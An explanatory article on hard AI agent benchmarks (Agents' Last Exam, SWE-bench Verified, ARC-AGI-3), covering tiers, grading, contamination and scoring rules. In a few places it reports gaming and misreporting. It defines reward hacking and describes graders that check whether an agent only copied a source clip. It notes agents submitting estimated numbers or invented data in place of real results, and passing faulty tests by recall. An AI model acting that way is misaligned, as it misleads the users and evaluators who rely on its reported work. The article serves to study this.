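# Benchmarks with Unsolved Top Tiers: Measuring AI Agents on Very Hard Tasks

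## What is an unsolved top tier, and why build one?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of grading the results, so people can compare systems with each other and over time. Benchmarks for agents, which are language models that act over many steps through tools such as a shell, a browser or a desktop, contain jobs such as repairing a program, drawing up accounts or working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Some benchmark makers sort these jobs into tiers by difficulty. The top tier contains the jobs they rate hardest, and it counts as unsolved while the best agents complete almost none of them. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents such a benchmark, built from professional work in 55 fields. The agents tested completed on average less than 1% of its hardest tier.

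### One task, from instruction to score

In an invented task, an AI agent is told to combine a bookshop's twelve monthly sales spreadsheets into one workbook that gives each month's total and leaves out duplicate sales. The instruction does not mention that the March file has nine duplicate rows.

A language model by itself cannot open a file. It takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it the instruction and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, such as one that lists the files in a folder, and the harness runs the command and returns the output. This repeats until the model submits its work or uses up its budget. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic LLM (large language model) as an LLM plus a harness. A benchmark score therefore measures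 the model and harness together. In the runs of Sun and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20.4% of all tasks in a harness called Cursor and 13.2% in Claude Code, the model maker's own harness.

The agent works in an environment, normally a virtual machine that starts from the same state every time. In *Agents' Last Exam*, the machine holds a read-only folder of inputs, the applications, a folder for the agent's output, and a folder of reference answers that the agent cannot see. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls each attempt at a task a trial and runs several per task because a model's output varies between attempts.

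The grader is the program, person or model that then decides whether the result is correct. A short program is enough for the bookshop task. It gives a score of 0 if the workbook is missing or doesn't open, and otherwise compares the twelve monthly totals with the reference. Suppose the agent merged everything but overlooked the duplicates, so that eleven totals are right and March is wrong. With partial credit, a score between 0 and 1 for work that is correct in part, the agent gets 11/12, or about 0.92. The attempt still counts as a failure in the pass rate, which is the share of tasks completed in full.

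The pass rate and the mean score can differ widely. OpenAI's Codex harness, running GPT-5.5, passed none of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*, yet its mean score there was 11.2 out of 100. A score of 0.92 is of little use to the bookshop's owner, who has to file the accounts, but it is quite useful to a researcher who wants to know whether agents are getting closer to passing.

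Benchmark makers often also report a human baseline, which is how well people do on the same tasks. The baseline depends heavily on who is tested and how their results are counted. For ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that over 400 people tried, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives a baseline of 100% for panels of experts and 60% for the average individual. An agent that scored 80% would be below human level by the first baseline and above it by the second.

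If the makers publish the bookshop task with its answer, both can end up in the next model's training data or on a web page that an agent can look up. This is called contamination, and it lets a system score well by recall. Benchmark makers usually guard against it by publishing some tasks as samples and keeping a private set for the official scores. Sun and colleagues released 150 of their 1,490 tasks and plan to release others over time while retiring old ones.

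### Two ways to lose the signal

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. A benchmark can also be so hard that nearly all systems score about zero, which hides the differences between them. This is called the floor effect.

In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) produced both failures from one set of results. They took ALE-Bench, a set of forty programming contests scored in points (unrelated to *Agents' Last Exam*), and changed only the pass mark. When the mark was set at the median human contestant's level, the ten best models released after 2025 were statistically tied. When it was set at the contest winner's level, those ten split into two groups, but 89% of the earlier models and 73% of the later ones scored zero on every contest. Raising the mark shifted the range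 of ability that the benchmark could distinguish but did not widen it. When they scored each run against six marks at once, the later top ten split into three distinguishable groups and the earlier top ten into two.

Tiers do something similar with tasks instead of marks. On the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Grok CLI with Grok 4.3 both have a pass rate of 0.0%. On the easiest tier, Codex's pass rate is 38.1% and Grok CLI's is 9.0%. The hardest tasks alone would have hidden this fourfold difference, but they leave more room than the easiest to measure progress in later models. Because one attempt at one task costs $3 to $10 on average and can take hours, Sun and colleagues suggest using the easiest tier for rapid iteration and reserving the hardest for milestones.

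### How SWE-bench filled up

SWE-bench, a test of software repair, is the best-known benchmark to have gone from near-zero scores to saturation. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) started from about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed code changes, in 12 popular Python projects. It kept those that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, provided at least one test failed before the change and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks. The model receives the issue report and the unrepaired code. The grader applies the model's change and runs the tests, including a median of 51 per task that check whether existing features still work. All of the tests must pass.

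In October 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45 of them. Part of the difficulty came from the set-up, because Claude 2 was not working as an agent. A keyword search chose the files it read, and it wrote its change without running anything. When the researchers gave it the exact files that the human fix had changed, it solved 4.8%. They also made SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks that were more self-contained, because they thought the full set might intimidate teams with early systems.

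OpenAI followed in August 2024 with SWE-bench Verified, 500 of the tasks that software developers had checked for fairness. AI companies began routinely reporting their scores on it when they released models. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page documenting the research institute's own runs, describes a much more elaborate setup than the keyword search Claude 2 had. The model gets a command line and editing tools inside a container with no network access. It may use up to 2 million tokens (fragments of words), not counting text that it rereads from a cache. Epoch also deletes the project's history after the date of the issue, because that history contains the human fix. When the institute overhauled its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores rose significantly with no change in the models.

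By that month the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% half a year before. (This isn't directly comparable with the 1.96%, which comes from the full set rather than the 500.) On 23 February OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting the figure, because some tests rejected correct solutions and because the benchmark was contaminated. The tasks come from public code on which many companies train their models. OpenAI compared this to showing students the exam beforehand, which will improve their results even if they don't memorise the answers. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the human fix word for word. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could also recall fixes from hints. In 2023 Jimenez and colleagues had suggested continually adding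 issues that arose after a model's training, which isn't possible with a fixed list of 500.

Scores kept rising anyway. In April, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview and described a "striking leap" on many benchmarks. The model scored 93.9%, up from the 80.8% Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. The new score is hard to interpret because OpenAI's reviewers had found serious faults in about 82 of the 500 tasks. A model that scores 93.9% must have passed at least fifty or so of the faulty tasks, either by guessing what a test required or by remembering it.

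Meanwhile, Dong and colleagues found that the top ten agents on the official leaderboard were within 3.6 points of one another in September 2026, compared with 19.2 points two years earlier, and that no two of them differed significantly. Together, though, the ten had solved 91% of the tasks, and no single agent had come close to that. Dong and colleagues also examined 57 flagship model cards (the documents that companies publish with a major model), in which the last SWE-bench Verified score dates from April 2026. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the successor, but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken.

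Twenty-eight months separate Claude 2's score of 1.96% from OpenAI's announcement. New tasks are slow and expensive to make. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) reports more than 31,000 hours of labour for its sixty research tasks. That much work gives benchmark makers good reason to include tasks that agents nearly always fail, because a task that agents can partly do today may stop being a useful measure before it has justified the effort of making it.

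### Four kinds of unsolved task

The meaning of a zero score depends on who can do the task. Agents fail at most of the professional work in *Agents' Last Exam*, though experts can do it. The experts supplied projects they had already finished over days or weeks, so a human solution exists and the agent only has to match it.

Other tasks need no expertise. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes small turn-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover even the goal. People without special training can solve all of them, but in March 2026 the leading AI systems scored below 1%. The score depends on the number of moves as well as on wins. To beat the benchmark, an AI system has to be at least as efficient with its moves as people are, on average, across a private set of games it hasn't seen before.

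Agents make progress on a third kind of task mainly when a person spells out the steps. Zhou and colleagues gave 18 combinations of harness and model the same research projects with more and with less guidance. The average score was 50.91 out of 100 with the full procedure and 26.62 when the agents had to find the method themselves. The lower score is still well above zero, so "unsolved" is a matter of degree here.

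Finally, there are tasks that nobody has done. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of questions from research mathematics that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. There can be no answer key, but Epoch AI has a program for each problem that checks proposed solutions.

Every agent may also fail a task because something is wrong with the task. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examined 125 command-line tasks that no agent had solved, and only 78 remained candidates for real difficulty. The rest needed repair, exclusion or more evidence.

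Only one of the four kinds, open problems, goes beyond what people have shown they can do. An agent that solved the other three would have caught up with human experts, untrained players and researchers who choose their own methods, but only on those particular tasks. This matters because some makers link their benchmarks to superintelligence, which usually means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions differ. Zhou and colleagues emphasize exploring the unknown and creating new knowledge that others can verify, and say little about how far AI must surpass people. The ARC Prize Foundation instead aims at artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

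## How is a hardest tier built from professional work?

One of the hardest tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* comes from plastics manufacturing. Sun and colleagues give the agent a file of process settings and a project in Moldex3D, a program that simulates how molten plastic fills a mould. The agent has to enter the settings, simulate the filling, packing, cooling and warping of the part, and write the resulting pressures, forces, times and weights into a results file. The grader compares each number with a hidden reference and allows an error of 1%. Claude Opus 4.7, running in Claude Code, scored 0.476. It navigated the program and submitted a results file, but some of its numbers were estimates rather than output from a finished simulation.

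A score of zero in the hardest tier can mean different things depending on how a benchmark's makers choose professional tasks, grade them and sort them into tiers.

### From occupations to tasks

The makers, a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to cover professional work in general, so they began with O*NET, a US government database that describes the duties, activities and tools of each occupation. They used a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to screen all 1,016 entries, then merged variants of the same job. This left 117 occupations, which they grouped into 51 subfields by field, method and type of product. Experts helped to settle borderline cases. The makers added four subfields for digital work too new for the 2018 classification behind the database, bringing the total to 55.

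Work is in scope if it meets three conditions: a person can produce the main output at a computer, doing so takes expertise in the field, and a grader can check the result objectively. The mould simulation meets all three. So does a radiology task in which the agent gets nine chest X-rays, each marked by two readers for a collapsed area of lung, and has to pick the better marking. The first condition excludes manual trades. The third excludes much office work, because reviewers reject any task whose only proposed grading method is to ask a model such as GPT-4 whether the result looks correct, unless someone can rebuild the task around an output that a program can check.

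The experts uploaded old projects to a website, where AI tools helped them specify the description, input files, software, expected output and grading method. Reviewers gave verdicts like those of an academic conference, from major revision to strong accept. Engineers then turned the accepted proposals into working environments, did a trial run, and went back to the expert if the instructions had gaps. Finally, a committee of experts checked whether the reference answer was right, whether the grader's tolerances were reasonable, and whether the agent would have enough information to finish the job. A mistake on any of these points could make a capable agent fail.

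This process yielded 960 workflows, and the benchmark's 1,490 tasks are variants of them. Eighteen tasks, for example, require cutting paths for different workpieces and share a single grader. The task total therefore overstates the number of different jobs. The benchmark's breadth is also a little uncertain. Sun and colleagues say the public tasks cover all 55 subfields, but *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the newsletter of Berkeley RDI, the university centre that co-leads the project, reported 40 in July.

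### Grading with gates

Most of the graders follow a pattern called gate-and-score. The grader first checks whether the result meets a precondition, the gate, and scores the whole task 0 if it doesn't. It measures quality only for results that pass.

In the tasks about cutting paths, the agent plans how a machine tool should move to carve a part out of a block. The gate is a test for collisions and gouges. If the path passes, the grader simulates the cutting, takes 10,000 points on the resulting surface and measures how far they lie from the reference shape. The formula is

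score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2.0 mm).

Suppose 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and all of them are within 2 mm. The score is 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 1 = 0.86, which is not a pass. If the surface is perfect but the tool collides with something, the score is 0. This seems right because a collision in machining can wreck both the part and the tool.

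Gates also make it harder for an agent to reward hack, or get a high score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. In one film-editing task, the agent has to cut a bird out of green-screen footage and place it against a new background. One check is whether the agent edited the footage or just copied the source clip.

The disadvantage is that a gate can hide partial progress. Claude Opus 4.7 also attempted a task that requires turning an orchestral recording into a printable score, a MIDI file (a digital record of the notes) and a screenshot of the notation program. It exported the MIDI file, but there was no confirmed score or screenshot, so it got 0 before the grader compared any notes. The 0 therefore doesn't show how well it transcribed the piece. Similarly, the mean of 11.2 out of 100 that Codex with GPT-5.5 got on the hardest tier doesn't measure how much of the work it did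 correctly, and could greatly understate it on tasks like this one.

Ordinary code grades 93.2% of the published workflows. The rest use a language model as judge, mostly for pictures and video. The model answers only narrow questions, such as whether an orange circle appears in the corner of a game window, and code adds up the answers. Sun and colleagues say they avoid model judges where they can because a new release of the judge could change the agents' ranking without anyone noticing, general questions about quality don't separate a nearly correct result from a correct one, and anyone can rerun code on saved work for free.

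Two earlier benchmarks of paid work, both from 2025, rely on human experts to judge results instead. GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues, has about 200 projects from occupations that contribute most to the economy. The Remote Labor Index, by Mazeika and colleagues, has about 250 from the freelance marketplace Upwork. Sun and colleagues count 16 of their 55 subfields in GDPval and 14 in the Remote Labor Index, though a comparison based on their own list of subfields was likely to favour their benchmark. Their stronger objection is that expert grading is expensive, since an expert has to look at every result from every new model.

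Human graders can recognise good work that the task's author didn't foresee, and they can judge work with no single right answer, such as a persuasive brief. A code-graded benchmark has to leave out much of such work or reduce it to the parts a program can check. A high score on *Agents' Last Exam* would therefore mostly be evidence about professional work with checkable results.

### Which tasks count as hardest?

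The public tasks fall into three tiers. Near-Term has 67 tasks that current agents can partly do. Full-Spectrum has 55, which the makers chose for breadth, aiming to include at least one from every subfield. Agents' results on it fall between their results on the other two tiers, although it wasn't designed as a middle tier. Last-Exam has the 38 hardest tasks, "on which most agents achieve a 0% pass rate". The name fits Berkeley RDI's view that an agent that passes can do the job.

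Sun and colleagues describe Near-Term and Last-Exam by how agents performed on them and don't give a rule for assigning tasks to either one, so it is unclear whether they expected the 38 tasks to be hard or picked them after watching agents fail.

The tasks give mixed evidence on whether the tiers were set in advance or by observed failure. One Last-Exam task is to download 1,500 Chinese annual reports and extract the details of each company's key technical staff. The same task with 300 reports is in Full-Spectrum, which looks like a judgement about size that someone could have made in advance. However, two tasks about redesigning a company's workflow are both labelled "L3", apparently a level of difficulty, yet they are in different tiers. The one in which a juice producer faces a supply shortage is in Near-Term, and the one in which a retail category loses its manager just before a promotion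 is in Last-Exam. If the designers' levels had decided the tiers, both tasks would be in the same one, so observed failure probably played at least some part.

When tasks are chosen because models failed them, a score of zero shows little about how close those models are to solving them. If a teacher makes a test from the 38 questions that this year's class got wrong, this year's class scores zero on it, but next year's class, with different gaps, may do noticeably better. Choosing tasks by failure also selects faulty ones, like many of the unsolved command-line tasks described earlier.

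The whole Last-Exam tier is public, and the tasks that Sun and colleagues keep private are easier on average. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had a higher pass rate on all the tasks, public and private, than on the public ones alone. The ranking of subject areas was similar, with a correlation of 0.89. Contamination is harder to rule out because none of the hardest tasks are private. Anyone can download the input files, but Sun and colleagues release the reference answers only to people they approve.

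### Scores on the three tiers

The fourth version of the paper, dated 27 October 2026, mainly covers models from the first half of the year. An archived copy of Sun and colleagues' leaderboard from 25 November includes newer models on the same tasks. Its tables have no headings, but the rows for older systems match the paper's figures for each tier. The table below gives pass rates in per cent and, in one column, the mean score out of 100.

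| Harness and model | Published in | Near-Term | Full-Spectrum | Last-Exam | Last-Exam mean score | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | Paper | 38.1 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 11.2 | 24.0 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | Paper | 34.3 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 22.0 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | Paper | 29.9 | 20.0 | 2.6 | 11.4 | 20.4 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Paper | 19.9 | 10.9 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 12.4 |
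| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | Leaderboard | 47.8 | 30.0 | 5.3 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | Leaderboard | 52.2 | 30.9 | 10.5 | 27.4 | 34.2 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Sol | Leaderboard | 50.7 | 29.1 | 13.2 | 26.7 | 32.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | Leaderboard | 53.7 | 32.7 | 15.8 | 33.9 | 38.2 |

The tier has 38 tasks, so each pass adds 2.6 percentage points to a score. In the paper's main comparison, four combinations of harness and model each passed one Last-Exam task, and the others passed none. The average pass rate is about 0.7%, which the paper reports as "below 1%".

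Early reports instead gave 2.6%, repeating the launch announcement, in which Sun and colleagues called it the average for the hardest tier. In a talk on 30 June, they put the figure below 1%. They may have mistaken the best result for the average in the announcement, since the best result of any system in the fourth version is one task in 38, which is also 2.6%. It's also possible that the underlying runs changed, because the best agent's score on all tasks was 26% in the announcement and is 24.0% in the fourth version.

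Both numbers are now out of date for the best agents. Claude Opus 5.5 passed six of the 38 tasks. The average over all 45 entries on the archived leaderboard, old and new, is about 3.7%, and 21 entries passed none. The improvement wasn't confined to the easier work, since the pass rate rose by about 16 points on both Near-Term and Last-Exam from Codex with GPT-5.5 to Claude Code with Opus 5.5.

Some of the zero scores in the paper are also higher on the leaderboard. Claude Code with Claude Fable 5 has no Last-Exam passes in the paper but three on the leaderboard, where a note warns that Anthropic may have served a different variant of the model from the published one. Codex with GPT-5.5 went from none to one. With only 38 tasks, a score of zero is compatible with a true pass rate of several per cent.

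### Model, harness and money

Sun and colleagues separated the model's contribution from the harness's by holding one fixed and varying the other. With the open-source harness OpenClaw, the pass rate on all tasks ranged from 4.3% (Grok 4.3) to 21.1% (GPT-5.5), a difference of 16.8 points. Pass rates differed by 4.9 points across five harnesses running GPT-5.5, and by 7.2 points across three harnesses running Claude Opus 4.7. They conclude that the choice of model matters roughly three times as much as the choice among well-engineered harnesses.

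I would expect the set-up alone to produce some of that gap, because it included more models than harnesses and the models ranged from weak to strong.

The paper's results for GPT-5.4 also fit the conclusion badly. The model passed 20.5% of the tasks with the OpenClaw harness, 11.8% with ALE-Claw (a simplified version of OpenClaw that the makers wrote) and 7.2% with Codex. Changing only the harness shifted the pass rate by up to 13.3 points, nearly as much as the difference between the best and worst models.

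Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. On the archived leaderboard from Sun and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna in Codex passed 25.0% of all tasks for a total of $21, while Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code passed 27.0% for $3,985. On the Last-Exam tier, GPT-6 Luna had four passes for $7, and Claude Opus 4.8 had one for $1,805.

The time limit isn't the main obstacle either, at least not directly. The harness stops each run after five hours, although the experts' projects took days or weeks. Only 6.4% of the Last-Exam runs reached the limit, and the runs that ended sooner had a mean score of 7.0 out of 100. In most cases, the agent stopped on its own with the job unfinished or wrong.

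### Why the agents failed

Sun and colleagues analyzed the public tasks that Claude Code with Opus 4.7 had failed, excluding runs that hit the time limit. OpenAI's Codex read the records of each run and wrote a short analysis citing the evidence, and GPT-4o then assigned each analysis to a category.

Errors of approach made up 47% of the failures: in 30% the agent chose a wrong strategy, and in 17% it gave up early or left out part of the required output. Another 31% were errors of understanding, either gaps in specialist knowledge (25%) or invented data or results (6%). The remaining 22% were errors of execution, which were files in the wrong format (10%), programming bugs (8%) and trouble with graphical interfaces (4%).

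Gaps in domain knowledge account for a quarter of the failures in Sun and colleagues' analysis, which doesn't really support their conclusion that domain knowledge is the main bottleneck. They reach that conclusion by adding understanding errors and approach errors together, which gives roughly three quarters of the failures. But they define an approach error as one where the agent understood the domain and chose the wrong plan. Even the one-quarter figure is rough, because language models did both the analysis and the sorting, and for only one combination of harness and model.

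In the public tasks, 34% call for graphical software as the main tool. Every agent in the main comparison could click, type and take screenshots, but most made little use of these abilities and wrote scripts instead. In the X-ray task, Claude Opus 4.7 examined only a few of the nine images in detail and decided the later cases from the coordinates of the markings. It produced all three required files and scored 0.333.

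### The newer leaderboard

The makers plan to replace the public tasks about every six months. Snorkel AI, which helps fund and build the benchmark, runs a leaderboard called *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* that uses 122 tasks. On 23 November 2026 the top system on it was Gemini 4 Carbon in ALE-Claw, with a pass rate of 45.9%. Two days later, a summary on Sun and colleagues' archived page ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, with 47.5%.

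Scores on the new task set aren't comparable with scores on the original. GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed 34.2% of the original tasks and 42.6% of the new ones, and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 38.2% to 43.4%. The gains may reflect an easier mix of tasks, repairs to faulty ones, or both. Headline figures may also be mean scores rather than pass rates. Gemini 4 Carbon's mean score is 77.4.

Leaving out the hardest tier would not produce the new set, even though the 67 Near-Term and 55 Full-Spectrum tasks add up to 122, because some tasks belong to more than one tier. The sizes of the three tiers sum to 160, but there are only 152 different tasks. OpenClaw with GPT-5.5 passed 24 tasks in Near-Term, 10 in Full-Spectrum and none in Last-Exam, a total of 34, but its overall pass rate of 21.1% corresponds to 32 different tasks. At least two tasks must therefore belong to both of the easier tiers, which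 leaves at most 120 different tasks between them.

Snorkel AI's sample tasks for version 1.1 include extracting figures from a company's annual filing and laying out a circuit board, both of which are on the paper's list of Last-Exam tasks. The new set very probably contains some of the hardest tier, but Snorkel AI doesn't break the results down by tier, so they don't show how agents did on that part. The most recent score for that tier alone is still the 15.8% that Claude Opus 5.5 got on the original 38 tasks.

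## Why did agents score below 1% on games that untrained people can solve?

The tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* require years of training, but the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, need no expertise. No leading language model reached 1% at the launch in March 2026, because the models failed to work out most of the games. The official harness also made it hard for a model to retain what it had learned, and the scoring rule gives little credit for a level solved with many wasted moves. By September, one model had scored 62.7% in the official harness and 99.9% in another that preserved its reasoning.

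### A game as the player meets it

The game s5i5 has eight levels and opens on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can click on the cells, but nothing on the screen explains what a click does or how to win. ARC Prize keeps the game's proper name secret because it might give away the goal. GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model behind the September scores, kept notes while playing, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes some of them. According to these notes, clicking in one place lengthens a coloured part of the picture, clicking in another shortens a different part, and a third control rotates something. A player who has discovered all this still has to guess the goal and plan a sequence of moves. One of Astra's plans was to extend the colour 8 part to a length of 3, retract the colour 10 part to 2, and then shorten the colour 8 part to 1.

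The other games have the same format. In each turn the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes a move or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. *ARC-AGI-3* leaves out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players need a basic understanding of objects, shapes and simple physics, and that some things on the screen may be pursuing goals of their own. The first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

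A language model receives each grid as text. Its prompt states that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that it should reply with an action. It can't run code or use other tools.

The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses another 55 for its official leaderboard and calls these semi-private, because it has to send them to AI companies' servers to test the companies' models. It keeps the last 55 for a prize competition. The mechanics of the hidden games overlap little with those of the public ones, so practice on the public games should help little.

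### How people set the difficulty

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, where 486 people made 2,893 attempts. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved, and had at most half an hour per game. About ten people tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. Otherwise it went back to its developer, who could watch replays to see where players got stuck.

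A game also had to be hard to win by accident. The two best entries in a 2025 preview contest mainly searched through possible moves for a winning combination, and the better one scored 12.58% on games it hadn't seen. For the final set, programs played each game at random for up to a million steps. The foundation allowed random play to solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, but it was more lenient with tutorials. For example, random play solves the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries.

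The claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that at least two people solved each game, not that a typical person can solve them all. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers the 25 public games, all ten people who tried the game r11l solved it, but only 2 of 14 solved bp35. Overall, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% under the benchmark's own scoring rule. Alberto writes in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score over 90%, which is far too high for the average tester.

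### From moves to a score

The score measures how many moves an agent needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time. Only moves that affect the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives the current rule, which has four steps:

1. For each level, rank the people who completed it by the number of actions they used. The person in the middle sets the human baseline. With four or five people, that is the one in third place.
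2. Give the agent a level score of (human baseline actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15. A level that it didn't complete scores 0.
3. Average the level scores for each game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The result can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.
4. Average the scores for all the games.

If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and an agent that takes 100 scores (10/100)² = 1%. Without the squaring, they would score 50% and 10%. The foundation squared the ratio to separate agents that play nearly as efficiently as people from agents that finish the level by trying everything.

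(The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 1.32. The paper's text and the online documentation both give 1.15.)

Official runs also limit the number of actions, because testing a model on the full set can cost tens of thousands of dollars. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. The agent in the second example would therefore have to stop after 50 actions, when completing the level would still have earned it 4%. A solution that late adds little to the level's score, so the foundation considers the limit's effect negligible. But the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent stopped on level 2 never gets to try level 3, which carries more weight and which it might have played better.

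An agent can complete quite a few levels and still score near zero. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. If an agent completes the first two levels with five times the human number of actions, its score for the game is (1 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.04) / 15 = 0.008, or 0.8%. It could do this in all 55 semi-private games, completing 110 levels, and its total would still be below 1%. An agent that matched the human baseline on the first level of four games and completed no other levels would score about 0.5%. The public games have between six and ten levels, so a first level is worth even less in those.

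The launch scores were probably low mainly because the models didn't complete levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected agents to solve games but use many more actions than people. In September, it reported that the pattern was closer to all-or-nothing, with leading models generally playing about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works. Those models were stronger than the ones tested in March, but if the same was true of the March models, the squaring lowered their scores relatively little.

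In *momom2's Shortform*, momom2 argued that the rule is close to a yes-or-no test of whether an agent matches the best human. "Best" is an overstatement, because the baseline is now the median among players who completed the level. But the rule does give little credit for beating that baseline. In one run, GPT-6 Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, and no agent can score more than 100% for that.

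### Why 0.37% became 0.50%

The best score at launch depends on which version of the scoring rule one uses. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, a news report from March, gives the original results. The baseline for each game was then the second-best of ten players, and a level score couldn't exceed 1. The foundation changed both in April. On at least one level, finishing in the fewest moves could depend on a lucky early choice, so one lucky player could set a baseline that others had no fair chance of reaching. The cap also meant that a player who fell short of the baseline on one level would score below 100%, even after easily beating it on every other level.

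| Model | Score in March (%) | Score in the April paper (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Both changes make the rule more lenient, so they can explain why three of the scores rose. They can't explain why GPT-5.4's fell, because a more lenient rule never lowers the score for the same moves. The foundation may have run some models again or used different settings. The ranking means very little when scores are this low. With 55 games, completing the first level of one five-level game as efficiently as a human adds 0.12 percentage points, so four more such levels would have put any of the four models in first place.

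### A hand-made harness

Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tried the harnesses on the whole public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. A team from Duke University built a harness that lets the model write Python code to search the record of its past moves. This helps because each grid has 4,096 cells, and a long series of grids is soon more than a model can read at once. With the Duke harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 and 0% on bp35. Without it, the model scored 0% on both.

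The 97.1% score shows that the model could read the grids and send valid moves, so the test's format can't have stopped it. According to the paper, tr87 isn't one of the three games the researchers worked on, although The Decoder described it as a known environment. The harness therefore seems to have worked on one new game and failed on another, while the foundation also concludes that a harness made for familiar games doesn't help with unfamiliar ones. People find bp35 hard too, as 2 out of 14 solved it, compared with 6 out of 12 for tr87.

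ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists results on the public games from harnesses of every kind, provides somewhat better evidence. In April the foundation entered a harness of its own, built with as much human intelligence as possible, which scored 95.3%. OpenClaw, the general-purpose harness that Sun and colleagues also used, scored 5.2% in May, even though it had a memory and could run code. Some other entries did much better, including DreamTeam, in which six agents together write a program that simulates the game they are playing. It scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000. Since anyone can study the public games before building a harness, these scores don't measure how well a system would cope with a new game, and the foundation keeps them off the official leaderboard.

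### The rise of the official score

Scores improved little for several months. According to Alberto, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1.5%, and then GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at least as efficiently as people.

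The foundation attributed the jump to better reasoning. Another possibility is that Anthropic, which developed Opus 5 after the format became public, trained it on similar puzzles. The company hasn't explained the gain. On Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the genre, although the Witness results can't show what data Anthropic used. Hiding the official games prevents a model from memorising them, but a company can still train on thousands of similar games.

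### Which figure counts?

OpenAI's staff doubted that GPT-5.6 Sol was as bad at simple games as its 7.8% score implied, so they looked at how it had played. OpenAI explained at the end of July that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history grew beyond 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that limit fits at most about 42 grids.

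The company reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

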